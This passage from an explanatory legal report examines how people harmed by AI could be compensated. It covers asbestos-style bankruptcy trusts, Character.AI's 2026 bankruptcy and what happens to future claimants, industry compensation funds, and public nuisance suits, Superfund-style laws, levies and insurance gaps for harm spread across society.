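| Treat everyone equally | $6m (30 percent) | $24m (30 percent) |

Equal treatment seems fairer, since nobody chooses when to fall ill. But it depends on the forecast of $80 million. Suppose the trust pays 30 percent from the start and the forecast is wrong:

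| Later claims turn out to be | Rate that would have treated everyone equally | Result of paying 30 percent throughout |
|---|---|---|
| $20m | 75 percent | $18m is left over |
| $80m | 30 percent | The money lasts exactly |
| $180m | 15 percent | The last $100m of claims get nothing |

A trust can rarely recover overpayments, so a cautious trustee will set the first payments below the actuary's best estimate. If they prove too low, the trust can send people more money later, though some may have died by then.

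### Section 524(g) and the fight over estimates

Congress wrote the Manville approach into the Bankruptcy Code in 1994, as section 524(g). A court can send all present and future asbestos claims against a company to a trust if the plan meets several conditions:

- A representative has acted for future claimants.
- At least 75 percent of the present claimants who vote have approved the plan.
- The company will make further payments to the trust, which can take a majority of the company's shares in specified circumstances.
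- The trust will value and pay similar present and future claims in much the same way.

Trusts usually assign each disease a value and pay a set share of it, called the payment percentage. The US Government Accountability Office reported in 2011 that these percentages ranged from 1.1% to 100%, with a median of 25%. Trustees review the percentages as new claims arrive.

The representative has a weak bargaining position because future claimants, unlike present ones, can't vote to block a plan. They also can't tell their representative what they want, and the company often proposes the candidate for the job.

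Both groups have an interest in a high estimate of the company's total liability, because it can bring more money into the trust. In the bankruptcy of Garlock, which made asbestos gaskets, the two groups' experts estimated its present and future mesothelioma claims at roughly $1.25 billion, based largely on what Garlock had paid to settle earlier cases. In January 2014, Judge George Hodges put the figure at $125 million.

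Judge Hodges found that the old settlements were inflated because some claimants' lawyers had withheld evidence of exposure to other companies' asbestos, and because Garlock had settled cases to avoid the cost of trials. He allowed Garlock to investigate 15 of its past cases fully and found that lawyers had withheld evidence in every one. Garlock and its affiliates later agreed to a compensation plan worth about $480 million, nearly four times the judge's estimate of $125 million, partly to end the dispute.

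An AI developer could not use section 524(g), which covers only asbestos. Courts have used their general powers to set up trusts for future victims of other products. In the bankruptcy of the airbag maker Takata, for example, a representative acted for people its airbags might later injure. But *Harrington v. Purdue Pharma* (2024) made such trusts harder to fund. The Supreme Court held that an ordinary bankruptcy plan can't release companies or people who are not bankrupt from victims' claims unless the victims consent. A developer's parent company therefore has less reason to contribute to a trust, because paying might not end the lawsuits against it.

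### Character.AI's bankruptcy

The companion chatbot service Character.AI is now the most prominent test of what happens to people harmed by AI when the company responsible goes bankrupt. Its owner, Character Technologies, filed for bankruptcy in Delaware on 12 October 2026 with more than $50 million in debt, according to Law360's *Character.AI Files Ch. 11 With $20M Sale Bid From Disney*. CBS News' *Character.ai files for bankruptcy, citing legal and operational woes* reports that the chief executive blamed "significant legal, regulatory and operational headwinds".

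Besides facing lawsuits, Character.AI was still losing $8 million to $9 million a month in August, according to 404 Media figures cited in Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026). Investors had valued it at $1 billion three years earlier.

On 2 December, the company named two winning bidders. A buyer called Smirks and Pangs would take over the platform for more than $32 million in cash and other consideration, and Disney would pay $20 million for a licence and some other assets, according to *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026). The cash part of the larger bid is $24.7 million, according to The News International's *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (2026). The two sales would therefore bring in about $44.7 million in cash, which is less than the company owes even before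 it pays its bankruptcy lawyers.

As of 5 December, the court had not approved either sale. It has scheduled a hearing for 7 and 8 December, and the company expects to close both deals around the end of the month.

In January 2026, Character.AI and Google agreed in principle to settle several suits by families whose children had died by suicide or suffered psychological harm. Fortune (2026) reports that the companies did not disclose the terms or admit liability. A Florida court dismissed the best-known case, which Megan Garcia brought over the death of her 14-year-old son, but gave the parties 90 days to finalise the settlement or reopen the case, according to JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026).

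If Character.AI still owed any family money in October, that family now has to claim it from the bankrupt company. Injury victims are usually paid after secured lenders and the costs of the bankruptcy. A family would be much safer if Google had promised to pay the whole settlement. Other people with claims will have to file them by the court's deadline, and the bankruptcy stops them from pursuing lawsuits against the company in the meantime. Bot Mutiny found no explanation in the early filings it reviewed of how the company's plan would treat those lawsuits.

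**Users whose injuries have not yet appeared.** According to its *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026), Character.ai wants to sell its assets free and clear of all claims, as far as section 363 of the Bankruptcy Code allows. *Character.ai's $10m sale hinges on moving chats without further consent* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the contract of 16 November went further. Before the sale could close, a court had to issue an order finding that the buyer was not liable for "any user interactions". The price has since more than tripled, and the auction announcement does not mention whether the clause is still in the contract.

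Suppose a user talked to the chatbot throughout 2025 and is diagnosed with a serious psychiatric illness in 2030. An asbestos case suggests how a Delaware court might approach the claim. In *Grossman's* (2010), a woman bought asbestos products in 1977 from a retailer that went bankrupt 20 years later, and she fell ill in 2006. The federal appeals court that covers Delaware held that her claim arose when she was exposed, so the bankruptcy could affect it. But the court left open whether the bankruptcy had ended her claim, because she might not have had fair notice.

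In 2009, General Motors sold its main business free and clear of most earlier claims against the company. In *Elliott v. General Motors* (2016), an appeals court in New York refused to enforce that protection against some owners of cars with faulty ignition switches, because the old company knew or should have known about the fault and had not given them proper notice of the sale.

A future Character.AI claimant could make a similar argument. The Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Challenges Plan to Auction Off Character.AI Users’ Private Chats* (2026) objects that Character.AI gave bidders information the court did not have about the company's safety failures and legal exposure. If that is right, the claimant could argue that the buyer knew about a danger that users did not. A general notice on the company's blog would do little to warn a 15-year-old who felt well at the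 time.

Winning that argument would not guarantee payment, because the buyer might still owe nothing under state law. Someone who buys a company's assets generally does not take on its liabilities, though there are exceptions, such as when the new company is really a continuation of the old one. Hong (2026) reports in *Character.AI will auction chats from 2.1 million minors' accounts Tuesday* that Smirks and Pangs was a day old when Character.AI chose it as the initial bidder, and that Character.AI asked the court to keep the name of its financial backer confidential. If the old company liquidates, its debts will not be discharged, but it will have no money to pay them.

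The judge could reduce this problem by reserving part of the sale price for later claimants and appointing someone to represent them. Today's creditors would receive less, and the representative would have even less evidence than the experts in Garlock had, because the past settlements are confidential.

Claimants would need records from the platform, which holds the chats of more than 21 million American accounts, including about 2.1 million registered to minors. It also holds the risk scores that the company gave to users it had flagged, which could help a claimant prove what the company knew about those users. In November, 42 attorneys general objected to the sale of this information. Hong reports that the initial contract did not require the buyer to keep the existing privacy protections or limit what it could do with the data.

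The company now says it will not transfer under-18s' accounts or data. That protects children from an unknown buyer, but a child who discovers an injury in 2031 may need those chats to prove it. Once the sale closes, the old company will have little money to store them and strong privacy reasons to delete them. Adults' chats will move with the platform to a buyer that has little reason to preserve evidence from before it took over.

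The court could protect both privacy and compensation by ordering an independent custodian to keep an encrypted copy of the chats, the risk scores and every model version. The custodian would open a user's file only for that user or under a court order. The cost could come out of the sale price. Users could still ask for their chats to be deleted, after a clear warning that they might be giving up evidence.

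### Open-weight models that outlive their developers

According to 404 Media's account of the chief executive's declaration, cited by Bot Mutiny, Character.AI had cut costs by adapting open-weight models instead of building its own. Anyone can download such a model and keep using it after the original developer has closed. A dormant fault in the model could first injure people years after the developer dissolved, and there may be nobody responsible for warning users or fixing it.

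Once the responsible company has gone, victims would have to seek compensation from the companies that adapted or deployed the model. The EU's product liability Directive exempts non-commercial open-source software, but a manufacturer that builds such software into a product can still be liable if the software makes the product defective. It is less clear whether a hospital that downloads a free model and runs it itself counts as a manufacturer, so its patients might have to prove that the hospital was careless.

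Open weights can help these victims because copies are likely to survive on many computers. An investigator can then test the original model even if its developer kept nothing. The investigator would still need the deployer's records to identify which version was involved, because thousands of altered versions may be in use.

### Funds that don't depend on one company

Lawmakers have sometimes spread the cost across an industry, so that a victim's payment does not depend on whether one company survives. Three of these schemes work quite differently:

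| Scheme | Who pays | What the claimant must prove | What is capped |
|---|---|---|---|
| US nuclear liability | Reactor operators, through $500m of insurance per site and then up to about $158m per reactor, collected from all of them after an accident | That the accident caused the harm; for the most serious accidents, operators give up the defence that they were careful | The total for each accident, at about $16 billion |
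| US vaccine injury fund | Vaccine buyers, through a tax of 75 cents for each disease that a dose prevents | A listed injury within a listed time, or else that the vaccine caused the injury | Pain and suffering, and payments for death, at $250,000 each; medical costs and lost earnings have no fixed cap |
| UK mesothelioma scheme | Insurers that now sell employers' liability cover, through a levy | The diagnosis, careless exposure by an employer, and that no employer or insurer can be found to sue | Each payment, at a fixed sum that depends on age |

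The nuclear scheme makes the surviving operators pay for one that has failed, which gives them a reason to watch each other. Trout reports that an industry body, after its warnings to a utility went unheeded, took them to the board and the regulator and helped force out the chief executive. The scheme suits a sudden disaster from a frontier model better than thousands of small injuries, because operators pay after a recognised accident. It also assumes that enough operators will still be in business to pay.

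A vaccine-style levy would fit the dosing adviser better. The money is collected when the product is sold, so patients harmed later can be paid even if the developer has closed. Where the science is good enough to list an injury, claimants don't have to prove what caused it. Kidney damage soon after an excessive dose could be listed, but depression after a year with a chatbot could not, at least with present evidence. The deadline would need to change, because vaccine claimants usually have three years from the first symptom, and in *Cloer* (2011) a federal appeals court held that this period runs even if nobody yet knows that the vaccine can cause the injury.

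The UK scheme deals most directly with companies that have disappeared. It makes current insurers pay for policies that nobody can trace, on the reasoning that the industry collected premiums for this risk and then lost many of the records. Insurers that exclude AI from their policies could fairly object to a similar levy, because they have collected no premiums for that risk. The UK scheme also started late. It covers only people diagnosed on or after 25 July 2012, so it left out many earlier victims whose employers had closed.

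A levy on sales would raise nothing from a free open-weight model. Lawmakers could instead charge companies that use such models commercially, perhaps according to the number of patients or customers affected. The EU's product liability Directive already allows, but does not require, member countries to set up schemes that compensate victims when the liable company is insolvent or has ceased to exist, preferably without using public funds.

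### The dosing case without a developer

Suppose the developer of the dosing adviser has dissolved and left only its three occurrence policies, which together pay their full $24 million. The first 200 patients are owed $30 million, and in the actuary's middle scenario another 100 come forward later with claims totaling $15 million.

If the first 200 patients share all the insurance money, each receives $120,000 and the later 100 receive nothing. If all 300 share it equally, each receives $80,000, but someone would have to hold back $8 million in 2032 for 100 people who don't yet know they are ill.

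## Dealing with damage spread across a whole society

Some of the damage AI may do has no particular victim. If doctors lose the ability to read scans without help, or voters lose access to reliable news, almost everyone is slightly worse off but hardly anyone has an injury they could sue over. Governments have tried to recover the cost of comparable damage from tobacco, opioid and social media companies, with mixed results.

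### How strong is the evidence?

Researchers worry about lost skills, a degraded supply of information and concentrated power. The evidence is best for lost skills. Bengio and colleagues cite a study of doctors at four Polish colonoscopy centres who had worked with AI support for three months. The share of unaided examinations in which doctors found a precancerous growth fell from 28.4 to 22.4 percent. Bengio and colleagues give the drop as 6 percent, but it was 6 percentage points, or about a fifth. The study had no comparison group of clinics without AI, so a change in patients or workload could explain part of the drop.

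Another study, of 666 people, found that heavier users of AI tools scored lower on a questionnaire about their own critical thinking, but this may be because people who dislike thinking hard use AI more. A randomised experiment with 2,784 participants avoids that problem. It found that people labelling data were less likely to correct an AI system's wrong suggestions when a correction took extra effort. This shows carelessness during a task but doesn't show a lasting loss of skill.

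The evidence on how AI affects information mostly concerns what people see and write. Bengio and colleagues cite a study in which people who wrote with a chatbot's help moved towards the opinions in its output, both in their text and in their own views. Hilbert cites an analysis of 151 algorithm audits that found about 8 to 10 percent of recommendations were potentially harmful. Neither result shows that the public is worse informed than it was before chatbots. AI also makes medical and scientific topics easier to understand, so the overall effect could be positive or negative.

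The evidence on concentrated power comes mainly from individual incidents. In November 2024, changes to Google's search algorithms cut traffic to independent Turkish media outlets by 60 to 80 percent, according to Allmendinger and colleagues. This suggests that one company's decision can badly hurt a country's press. It doesn't show that power is becoming more concentrated, or how much of the change is due to AI.

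Bengio and colleagues call it "highly speculative" that individual losses of autonomy could add up to wider social damage, and say researchers lack methods for measuring such effects. The damage may still be real, but a government that sued over it today would struggle to prove its size.

### Why individual lawsuits fail

Suppose doctors made errors in 40 of every 1,000 prescriptions before they used the dosing adviser, and in 60 of every 1,000 after it was withdrawn, because they were out of practice. As with the missed tumours, each of the 60 patients can show only a one-in-three chance that the lost skill caused the error, so all 60 would lose their claims against the developer, even though the lost skill did cause 20 of the errors. When the harm is a degraded information supply, it may be impossible to identify even a group like these 60. Allmendinger and colleagues point out that harms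 to the public at large rarely give any individual a claim.

Responsibility is also hard to assign because so many parties contribute to the damage. A false story may pass from a language model to a website, then through a social network to a reader who wanted to believe it. The rules for dividing responsibility among companies start with an injured claimant, and there may not be one when the damage is spread across a whole society.

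A court would also need a baseline for measuring the damage. A doctor who trained in 2020 can lose a skill, but one who learned with AI from the start may never have had it. Newspapers were closing long before people used chatbots, so a court can't treat every later closure as damage from AI.

In Tran's classification of risks, slow and complex harms such as environmental degradation are the hardest group to deal with, because private insurance can't absorb them and states struggle to cooperate over them. Lost skills and degraded information seem to belong in this group too.

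### What companies tell their investors

If a harm rarely costs a company money, the company has little reason to warn investors about it. Allmendinger and colleagues tested this in November 2026 by comparing AI incidents with company filings to the US securities regulator. Companies must describe in these filings the risks that a reasonable investor would consider important.

The researchers sorted 9,001 incidents and the AI risks named in 18,229 filings from 328 companies into the same 24 types. For 1,901 of the incidents, a company involved had filed both before and after. They counted an incident as disclosed if the company's next regular filing named that type of risk, or if the company reported the incident itself. When Google's Gemini chatbot told a student to die, for example, filings by Google's parent company, Alphabet, already covered that type of harm. The filings contained no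 risk matching the case of the Turkish media outlets.

Filings disclosed the risk type for 67 percent of system failures, such as errors and security flaws, but for only 2 percent of "social system harms". That group covers disinformation and surveillance, damage to the information supply, and concentrated power. It does not include lost skills, so the finding does not apply to them.

Differences between companies don't explain the gap. Alphabet had disclosed the risk type in advance for 66 percent of its system failures and for none of its social system harms. The gap has also persisted as companies have written more about AI. The share of system failures missing from filings fell from 61 percent in 2016–19 to 19 percent in 2024–26, but 96 percent of social system harms since 2024 were missing.

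Matching by risk type is lenient, because a general sentence about a company's AI can count as disclosure of a specific accident, so the 67 percent figure is an upper limit. The result also depends on how finely the researchers divide the risks. Half of all 1,901 incidents were missing from filings, but only 26 percent would have been missing if any mention of an AI harm had counted. Language models did most of the sorting, though they agreed closely with a human on a sample of 100 incidents. The comparison leaves out private companies such as OpenAI.

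The researchers could not see what each incident cost, so the 2 percent figure fits two explanations: companies rarely pay for social harm, or they pay and don't disclose it. In a lawsuit in 2035, an old filing could help prove what a company knew about a risk in 2026, but such filings will seldom exist for social harms.

### Public nuisance

A public nuisance is an unreasonable interference with a right that everyone shares, such as the use of a road or a river. Governments usually bring public nuisance claims. They can ask a judge to make the defendant pay for abatement, which means reducing the problem, without proving which product hurt which citizen. These claims also suit harm that surfaces late, because a government can often sue for as long as the nuisance continues.

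Public nuisance law can sometimes reach conduct that was lawful at the time. In 2017, a California appeals court held three companies liable for promoting lead paint for use inside homes decades before the United States banned it, because they had known of the danger. They later settled for $305 million. Rhode Island's highest court had rejected a similar claim in 2008, partly because the companies no longer controlled the paint when it poisoned children. That objection would be weaker against a developer that runs its model in the cloud, because the developer still controls the model.

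In 1998, the largest cigarette makers settled with 46 states over the public cost of treating smokers. They agreed to pay about $206 billion over 25 years and to keep paying after that. A company's share depends mainly on how many cigarettes it sells, so the settlement works much like a tax on smoking. The states could spend the money as they liked, and most spent little of it on preventing smoking.

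The opioid epidemic costs the United States between $53 billion and $72 billion a year, according to one estimate cited in the Delaware Superior Court's *In re Albertsons Opioid Insurance Litigation* (2026). States, counties and tribes sued the companies that made, distributed and sold the drugs. The Klamath Tribes, for example, wanted to recover the cost of emergency services, addiction treatment, policing and lost productivity. Companies have negotiated settlements worth more than $50 billion. The agreement with the main distributors requires governments to spend at least 85 percent of the money on the epidemic, and divides it among states by population and measures of harm such as overdose deaths.

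Governments did less well when companies kept litigating. In 2021, Oklahoma's highest court overturned a $465 million judgment against Johnson & Johnson, ruling that nuisance law did not cover the sale of lawful products. In 2024, Ohio's highest court held that a state statute barred such claims, which undermined a $650 million award against three pharmacy chains.

In March 2026, a New Mexico jury imposed a $375 million penalty on Meta for thousands of violations (ABC News, *A look at major lawsuits against Meta and other social media companies*, 2026). In August, a judge ordered the company to pay another $567 million. *New Mexico AG claims 'victory'* (Lopez, 2026) reports that this order addressed the state's public nuisance claim.

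Judge Bryan Biedscheid found that Meta's platforms were a "significant contributing factor" in New Mexico's youth mental health crisis, so the state did not need to prove that Meta was the only cause. The Piñon Post's *NM judge slaps Meta with $567M child safety fund* (2026) reports that $420 million will go to treatment. The judge refused to order changes to Meta's algorithms, citing free speech and Section 230. Meta said it would appeal.

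Later in August, Meta agreed to pay about $17 billion to settle with most of the other states, ending a federal trial in its second week. The states had sought around $200 billion, according to Associated Press' *Meta Reaches $17B Settlement With States Over Teen Social Media Addiction* (2026), which puts their number at 47. *3 things districts need to know* (Arundel, 2026) puts the number at 52 states and territories and cites attorneys general who rank the deal among the largest state consumer protection settlements apart from tobacco.

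School districts are suing separately over what they spend on students' mental health. Fortune (2026) reports that Breathitt County, a small Kentucky district, was the test case for about 1,200 suits. The district settled before trial for $27 million, 8 percent more than its yearly budget, according to The Next Web's *Social media companies paid a school district more than its annual budget*. Meta paid $9 million, Snap and TikTok $8 million each, and YouTube about $2 million.

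Those shares came from bargaining. Meta paid about four and a half times as much as YouTube, although the jury in K.G.M.'s case had split responsibility 70 to 30. The individual cases due for trial in November also settled, on confidential terms (Bansal, 2026, *Social Media Addiction Cases Are Settling Before Trial. What Does It Mean?*). Because so many cases settle, appeals courts get few chances to decide whether a digital service can be a public nuisance.

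The social media suits are an imperfect model for AI, because they concern children's health and many of the children have been ill. A state suing over lost skills would need to persuade a court that the public has a right to doctors who can work without AI. A suit over degraded information would face a strong free-speech defence. Governments can challenge concentrated power more directly under competition law.

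### Superfund

The 1980 Superfund law is the clearest example of liability for old and lawful conduct. The government can clean up a site and charge its owners and the companies that dumped waste there, even if they were careful and broke no law at the time. Because each usually owes the whole cost, a company that pays more than its share can ask a court to make the others contribute. Taxes on oil and chemicals help pay to clean up sites whose polluters have vanished. Congress let those taxes lapse in 1995 and began to revive them in 2022.

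Retroactive liability has constitutional limits. In *Eastern Enterprises v. Apfel* (1998), the US Supreme Court ruled that a 1992 law could not make a company pay for retired miners' health care, because the company had left coal mining in 1965.

Hilbert's Superfund model fits social harm poorly. A polluted site has a boundary, chemicals that a laboratory can identify and a point at which it is clean, but the public's supply of information has none of these.

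Vermont and New York adapted the idea in 2024 to climate change, another harm that has no boundary. New York's law would collect $75 billion over 25 years from large fossil fuel companies, in proportion to their past emissions, to pay for climate adaptation. The federal government sued both states in 2025 to block the laws. A legislature could similarly charge AI developers according to how many answers their models had given. The number of answers would be a cruder measure of harm than emissions, because a tonne of carbon dioxide does the same damage whoever emits it, while one developer's answers may be much more accurate than another's.

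### Levies

A levy doesn't require anyone to establish which company caused which harm. Suppose medical AI companies sell $20 billion of products a year, and lawmakers want $200 million a year to keep doctors practising without AI. A 1 percent levy on sales would raise that amount, and a company with $5 billion in sales would pay $50 million.

Levies can also pay for individual injuries when the cause is uncertain. Hilbert notes that the American vaccine fund makes about 60 percent of its awards through settlements, without any finding that the vaccine caused the injury.

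The weakness of a levy is that it charges careful and careless companies at the same rate. Lawmakers could give a discount to companies whose customers keep their skills, but someone would have to measure those skills first. An ordinary levy also collects nothing from a company that has already closed.

| Tool | Who sues or collects | How companies' shares are set | Can it reach conduct that was lawful at the time? |
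|---|---|---|---|
| Public nuisance | States, counties and other public bodies | A judge's order, or bargaining | Sometimes, especially if the company knew of the danger |
| Superfund | Federal government, and companies that paid too much | Whole cost for each, unless it can prove a basis for division | Yes, within constitutional limits |
| Levy | Tax authority | Sales or another measure of activity | Usually charges only future sales |

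### The insurance gap

Insurance may not pay when a government wins a lawsuit, as the Delaware Supreme Court's 2022 ruling against Rite Aid shows. The pharmacy chain's policy covered damages "because of" bodily injury, and Rite Aid argued unsuccessfully that the two Ohio counties suing it over opioids would have had no extra costs if their residents had not been injured.

Seitz (2022) required a closer link in *Ace Am. Ins. Co. v. Rite Aid Corp*. The policy covered claims by an injured person, by someone suing on that person's behalf, or by a person or organisation that had treated the injury and could prove its cost. The counties wanted compensation for their own economic losses. They had expressly given up any claim for personal injury to avoid an Ohio statute that would have restricted their suits.

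Seitz thought that a claim by public hospitals for the demonstrated cost of treating injuries would probably qualify. But in a 2025 case about the pharmacy chain CVS, the same court held that suits describing care for numerous patients at county hospitals were still too general. In April 2026, the Delaware Superior Court applied both decisions to Albertsons, a grocery chain facing 109 opioid suits. Albertsons wanted California or Idaho law to apply, but the judge found that neither state had decided the point and followed Delaware's rule. A Californian AI developer in a Delaware court may get the same result.

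A government that sues for public nuisance doesn't have to prove each citizen's injury, but in Delaware, insurers then don't have to cover the claim. If a state claims $50 million for the general cost of dosing errors, the developer's policies probably won't cover it. They might cover a public hospital's $10 million claim for treating 100 named patients. A decline in doctors' skills isn't a bodily injury. Insurers can also argue, as they did in the Instagram case, that a deliberate design is not an accident. A small developer, unlike Meta, can't pay billions of dollars without insurance.

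### Liability, regulation or tax?

Supporters of liability can argue that it doesn't require anyone to predict the harm in advance, so a court can deal in 2035 with damage that no regulator imagined in 2026. Lawsuits also bring out internal documents, and one child safety campaigner told Bansal that Snap had settled because it feared what its documents would reveal. But a settlement can keep those documents out of a trial, and the harm may continue for years before a case reaches trial.

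Hilbert would add a specialised regulator, because courts lack technical expertise and can't act before anyone is hurt. The article's example is airport screening, which the United States made compulsory in 1973 and which cut hijackings from dozens a year to almost none. The comparison is too favourable to regulation, since everyone could recognise a hijacking and guards knew what to look for. A regulator trying to protect human skills might choose the wrong remedy. Bengio and colleagues describe a dilemma in which acting early can entrench rules that don't work, while waiting for proof can leave society exposed.

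Allmendinger and colleagues want public authorities to make social harms expensive, for instance through fines. Fines for prohibited practices under the EU's AI Act can reach €35 million or 7 percent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. But authorities can only fine a company for breaking a rule, and much of the damage may come from products that comply with every rule.

Lawmakers can impose a tax without showing that anyone broke a rule or identifying who caused the damage. The rate is hard to set when nobody knows the size of the damage, but they could tax only enough to pay for a particular remedy, such as regular practice without AI for doctors. If the remedy didn't work, they could end both it and the tax.

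Liability is best reserved for companies that conceal damage. A developer that measured a decline in its users' skills and hid the results would resemble the companies that promoted lead paint while knowing it was dangerous. For damage that nobody hid, a modest levy that funds a specific remedy is more promising, because the government doesn't have to prove how much each company contributed.

Lawmakers will still need a baseline, and for some skills it may soon be too late to measure one. Hospitals could test how well their doctors work without AI before installing a new system, and repeat the test every year. This would cost little, and nobody could recover the baseline in 2035 by testing doctors who had never worked without AI.
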